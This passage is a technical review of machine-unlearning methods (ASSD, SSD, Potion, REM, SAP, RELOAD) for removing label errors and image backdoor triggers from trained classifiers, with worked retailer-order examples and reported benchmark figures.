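The loss of data is a weaker explanation. At 5% errors, about 137,000 orders would still be left for retraining. If missing data were the main problem, retrained networks should get steadily worse as the error rate rises, but the largest one improves from 86.19% at 0.25% errors to 86.77% at 1%. The two training sets contain no inserted errors and differ in size by less than 1%, yet the improvement is nearly as large as ASSD's gain at 1%. Different training seeds could explain it, but Schoepf and colleagues do not report the seeds.

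The paper also reports no accuracy for a network trained on all the orders with none of the labels changed. That baseline would show whether the errors harmed the uncorrected networks and how much the loss of data affected the retrained ones.

Schoepf and colleagues also suggest that ASSD helps larger networks more because they memorise more errors. At 1% errors, the gains follow network size, at 0.61, 0.58 and 0.12 points from the largest network to the smallest. But the networks show little sign of memorisation. At that error rate, the uncorrected middle network gets 87.23% of the correctly labelled training orders right and 86.38% of the new ones. If it had memorised much of its training data, it would do far better on the training orders than on the new ones. The errors may still have shifted the general patterns it learned, but ASSD is designed to undo memorisation, which is a different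 kind of damage.

Schoepf and colleagues report accuracy only for the correctly labelled training orders and the test orders. They had changed the labels themselves, so they knew the true status of every mislabelled order. They could have measured the damage directly by counting how often each network predicted the altered status for those orders, and how often the true one, before and after ASSD.

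Most importantly, the test lacks a control in which ASSD "unlearns" correct orders. Shrinking specialised weights can reduce overfitting whichever records are used to choose them, so some or all of the gain may not come from removing the errors. A researcher could check this by running ASSD on the same uncorrected network, using as many correct orders as there are errors. ASSD would change the same share of weights. If accuracy on new orders rose less than it did in the original test, the difference would be evidence that removing the errors helped, while an equal rise would mean that the gain came from the shrinking itself.

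## Which errors can unlearning correct in practice?

Methods related to ASSD work best when the wrong records share a distinctive pattern, such as a mark an attacker has added to photographs. They do much worse on random mislabelling, the kind of error in the delay test. The later experiments tested SSD, which ASSD extends, and Potion, which builds on both, but not ASSD itself.

### When an audit misses some of the errors

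ASSD had a complete list of the errors in the delay test, but Goel and colleagues gave SSD incomplete lists. They whitened a few pixels in the bottom-right corner of 500 CIFAR-10 training photographs, 1% of the total, and gave all 500 the same label. A network trained on this data assigns that label to almost any photograph with the white mark, which researchers call a trigger. Goel and colleagues then gave the unlearning methods between 10% and 100% of the altered photographs.

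Given only 50 of the 500 altered photographs, SSD restored correct answers for new photographs that carried the trigger. Retraining brought no improvement when the list covered less than 80% of the altered photographs, because the network learned the trigger again from the ones left in the training data. But SSD also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 8.94 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.25 points on CIFAR-100. A loss of that size would outweigh ASSD's gains of less than one point in the delay test.

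This test assumed that the known bad records were a random sample of all the bad records. A company gets such a sample by carefully checking a random part of its data, but not by searching only one warehouse's records.

Incomplete lists cause a further problem for ASSD because it sets its threshold from the number of known errors. If the audit finds only 100 of the retailer's 1,000 wrong orders, ASSD selects about 0.10% of the weights instead of 0.69%, or four weights instead of 31 in a network of 4,500. This may be reasonable for scattered errors, since the retailer can only unlearn the 100 it knows about. But if all 1,000 errors came from the Friday backlog, the network learned one rule from all of them, and the number found is a poor guide to how many weights hold that rule. In *Potion*, Schoepf and colleagues acknowledge that ASSD's automatic threshold fails on triggers when the number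 of bad records is unknown.

Potion replaces the fixed threshold with a search. It uses ASSD's formula to turn an assumed number of errors into a threshold, and raises the assumed number by 10% at a time. After each step, it checks how often the network still gives the known bad records their wrong labels, and it stops when that rate has fallen to a fifth of its starting value. Potion also measures importance differently, using the network's outputs without the labels, in a way that produces fewer extreme values.

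Schoepf and colleagues tested Potion on triggers in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, again with 10% to 100% of the altered photographs known. They scored each method against a network retrained without any of the altered photographs. On this scale, Potion healed 93.72% of the damage, compared with 83.41% for SSD and 40.68% for retraining without the known photographs. The uncorrected network scored 18.24%. Potion lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.41 points on average, and SSD lowered it by 5.68.

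The version closest to ASSD combined Potion's search with SSD's original importance measure. It healed 87.52% of the damage and lowered accuracy by 3.76 points. When only one altered photograph was known, this version had no effect, while the full Potion method healed 68.01% of the damage.

### Whether the errors share a pattern

Few clerical mistakes follow a pattern as clean as a white mark in the corner. In a test closer to ordinary mislabelling, Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs in CIFAR-10, and SSD brought no improvement.

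To find out why, they compared the importance ratios in the two tests. With the trigger, a few weights had ratios of up to about 800, so SSD could remove the trigger by shrinking them. With the swapped classes, no ratio reached 200. They concluded that the confusion was spread over many weights, none of which stood out. If these figures come from CIFAR-10, part of the difference may be due to the size of the forget sets. The swap there affected ten times as many photographs as the trigger, and a larger forget set lowers the highest ratio that SSD can produce.

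Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, extended this comparison to random errors. They classify each task by its discovery rate and its regularity, which is how far the wrong records share a pattern. Random label changes have low regularity, swapped classes medium and triggers high. The retailer's typing slips would have low regularity, and the errors from its Friday backlog much higher.

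Missed errors can matter more when they share a pattern. A few of them can teach the network the whole pattern again, while missed random errors mostly affect the network's answers for those same records.

The researchers altered 1,000 training photographs at a time and tried ten discovery rates for each kind of error. Potion did well on triggers but failed on random label changes, even with a complete list of them. Averaged over all the tasks, it reduced a ResNet-9 network's accuracy on new photographs from 89.94% to 53.06%. Schoepf and colleagues explain that Potion relies on the bad data being stored in a small set of weights. This is likely for a trigger, but random errors have nothing in common, so the network is unlikely to store them together.

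In the retailer example, suppose a weight is 1,000 times as important to a wrong order as to an ordinary one. If it is that important to all 1,000 wrong orders, its importance ratio is about 91. If it is that important to only one of them, the other 999 dilute the average and the ratio is about 2. A network could therefore memorise every random error without producing any ratios that stand out. This matters for any method based on importance ratios, and it challenges ASSD's premise that the weights with the highest ratios hold the errors.

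Kodge, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025), in *SAP*, tested SSD directly on label errors and also found little benefit. When they changed 25% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random, a ResNet18's accuracy was 79.47% before SSD and 79.48% after. Retraining on the correct records gave 92.45%. However, SSD received only 1,000 of the wrong records, roughly a twelfth of them, and they suggest that this small sample may explain the result.

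SSD left the network almost unchanged, while Potion badly damaged it. The way the researchers chose the settings probably explains the difference. Kodge and colleagues tuned SSD on held-out photographs, and if no setting helps, tuning will favour one that barely changes the network. Potion keeps shrinking weights until the network stops giving the known wrong labels, however much this damages the network. ASSD has no such target and changes a preset share of the weights, so it might do less damage than Potion but also leave more errors uncorrected.

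The REM results do not refute the delay test. They came from image classifiers, while the delay test used small networks trained on order records. Potion's importance measure also ignores labels, which is a disadvantage when only a record's label is wrong. Finally, the delay test measured accuracy on new orders, which can rise even if the errors remain.

REM, the method the paper introduces, works on all three kinds of error. It adds spare neurons to the trained network and trains the original part to stop giving the known wrong labels. It then trains the enlarged network on all the data, sending every known error through the same group of spare neurons. These neurons absorb the mistakes, including some nobody has found, and REM then discards the neurons.

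Averaged over all the tasks, the network gave the true label for 81.16% of the altered training photographs after REM, compared with 35.33% before correction and 53.61% after retraining. Accuracy on new photographs rose much less, from 89.94% to 90.54%. Accuracy on new orders is more useful to a retailer, which does not need forecasts for deliveries that have already arrived. With triggers, correcting the network's outputs for old records also corrected its outputs for new ones, but Schoepf and colleagues found little connection between the two when the errors were random.

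### Random relabelling and other rivals

Random relabelling, a simpler way to unlearn, gives each wrong record a random new label and trains the network a little longer. Schoepf and colleagues rejected this approach when they designed ASSD because the orders in these records are real and only their labels are wrong. If an order arrived early but the clerk entered "on time", random relabelling could train the network to predict "late", which is also wrong.

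In one example, an image network had to forget the class "cat". It classified 0.3% of cats as ships before unlearning and 11.4% afterwards, although cats look much more like dogs than like ships.

This is weak evidence about label errors. The network had to forget every cat, so it could no longer give the right answer, whereas the retailer keeps thousands of correctly labelled orders of every status. The paper's title also calls the method "training-free", so training on random labels is unlikely to have caused the result.

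There is also reason to expect random relabelling to work, because random labels contain no pattern, while the correct records in the same training run do. If the new labels are drawn evenly from the three delivery statuses, about a third will be right by chance and another third will repeat the original mistake.

*Forget or Fine-tune* (Santana and Cordeiro, 2026) compared five unlearning methods on several kinds of label error and found that random relabelling and SalUn were the most consistent. SalUn concentrates its changes on the weights that respond most strongly to the wrong records.

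Fine-tuning also worked well, especially when the errors followed a fixed pattern, with one class mislabelled as a similar one. At a 40% error rate on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 89.36% to 92.79%, compared with 92.39% for random relabelling and 93.27% for retraining.

The tests also used Food-101N, a set of 310,009 food photographs in which about 20% of the labels are wrong. These are real errors rather than ones inserted for the test.

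| Method | Accuracy | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrected | 71.30% | None |
| Fine-tuning | 72.84% | 36 |
| SalUn | 72.86% | 45 |
| Random relabelling | 73.10% | 41 |
| Retraining | 74.19% | 422 |

Random relabelling took a tenth as long as retraining and achieved about 60% of the improvement. Its lead over fine-tuning is weak evidence that it works better, because each figure comes from a single run.

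Santana and Cordeiro tested neither SSD nor ASSD, and their error rates of 20% or more are far above the 1% in the retailer's example. Their results still weaken the case for ASSD in two ways. First, they suggest that the delay test may have underrated fine-tuning, which ran for only one epoch at about a quarter of the original learning rate. Santana and Cordeiro fine-tuned for ten epochs, and on CIFAR they used about two-thirds of the original rate. Second, they kept each method's settings fixed across all the CIFAR tests, so ASSD is not the only method that can work without tuning for each task.

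Incomplete lists were less of a problem with random errors than with triggers. In tests that unlearned between 25% and 100% of the inserted random errors, accuracy rose steadily with the share unlearned.

Other methods do not need a list of wrong records. SAP, Kodge and colleagues' method, takes the 1,000 training records that the network fits best and treats their labels as correct. It then suppresses internal signals that differ from the ones these records produce. This raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.61% to 87.66%.

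In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) address cases where the training data are gone. They deliberately mislabel some new examples, briefly train the network on them, and subtract the resulting change from the original weights. On Clothing1M, a set of clothing photographs with real label errors, this gained 2.84 points. Fine-tuning on correctly labelled examples gained 5.22, so the method is mainly useful when nobody can supply correct labels.

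### When is unlearning worth using?

The choice depends partly on how the retailer finds its errors. Checking a random sample by hand gives reliable flags but misses most of the errors. A rule such as "flag every order due on Friday and logged on Monday" finds nearly all the errors from the backlog, but it also flags orders that actually arrived on Monday. Software can flag the records that are hardest for a network to fit, but Kodge and colleagues point out that mislabelled records are difficult to distinguish from correct ones that are hard to learn.

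The effect of wrongly flagging correct records as errors is largely unknown. Goel and colleagues raised the problem in 2024 without testing it, and Santana and Cordeiro still listed it as untested in 2026. The effect could be serious for ASSD, which targets weights that specialise in unusual records. If the forget set includes rare but correct orders, such as the few from a remote supplier, ASSD may shrink the weights the network needs to predict them. Retraining without those orders would lose the same information.

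Some records have no correct delivery status, such as a customer return entered as a delivery. Removing them does not always help. When Santana and Cordeiro replaced 30% of the CIFAR-10 photographs with pictures that belonged to none of its classes, the network reached 95.11% accuracy, compared with 93.77% after retraining without those pictures. They suggest the network had learned something useful from the irrelevant pictures.

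The data the retailer has kept also limits which method it can use. ASSD can work without the correct orders. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* describes RELOAD, which needs the correct orders and a set of gradients saved at the end of training, but can work without the wrong orders. The paper reports that RELOAD also works when only 10% of the bad data is known.

| Method | Wrong records | Other training data | Further training |
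| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASSD, Potion | The known ones | One stored importance per weight | None |
| Random relabelling, SalUn, REM | The known ones | All of it | Several epochs |
| Fine-tuning | None | The correct records | One or more epochs |
| RELOAD | None | The correct records and stored gradients | Fine-tuning |
| SAP | None | 1,000 records that the network fits well | None |
| Task arithmetic (Mozafari and colleagues) | New, deliberately mislabelled examples | None | A short run |

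If the retailer still has its orders and its network is as small as those in the delay test, it can retrain after every audit and compare the old and new networks on recent orders with carefully checked labels. If it knows that the Friday backlog caused errors that the audit missed, it can also leave out every order from that backlog, though this would remove some correct orders too.

Unlearning saves much more time on large networks and datasets. Retraining on Food-101N, for example, took seven hours. But the experiments described here all used research datasets and networks that the researchers trained for the purpose, so none corrected a model that a company was already using.
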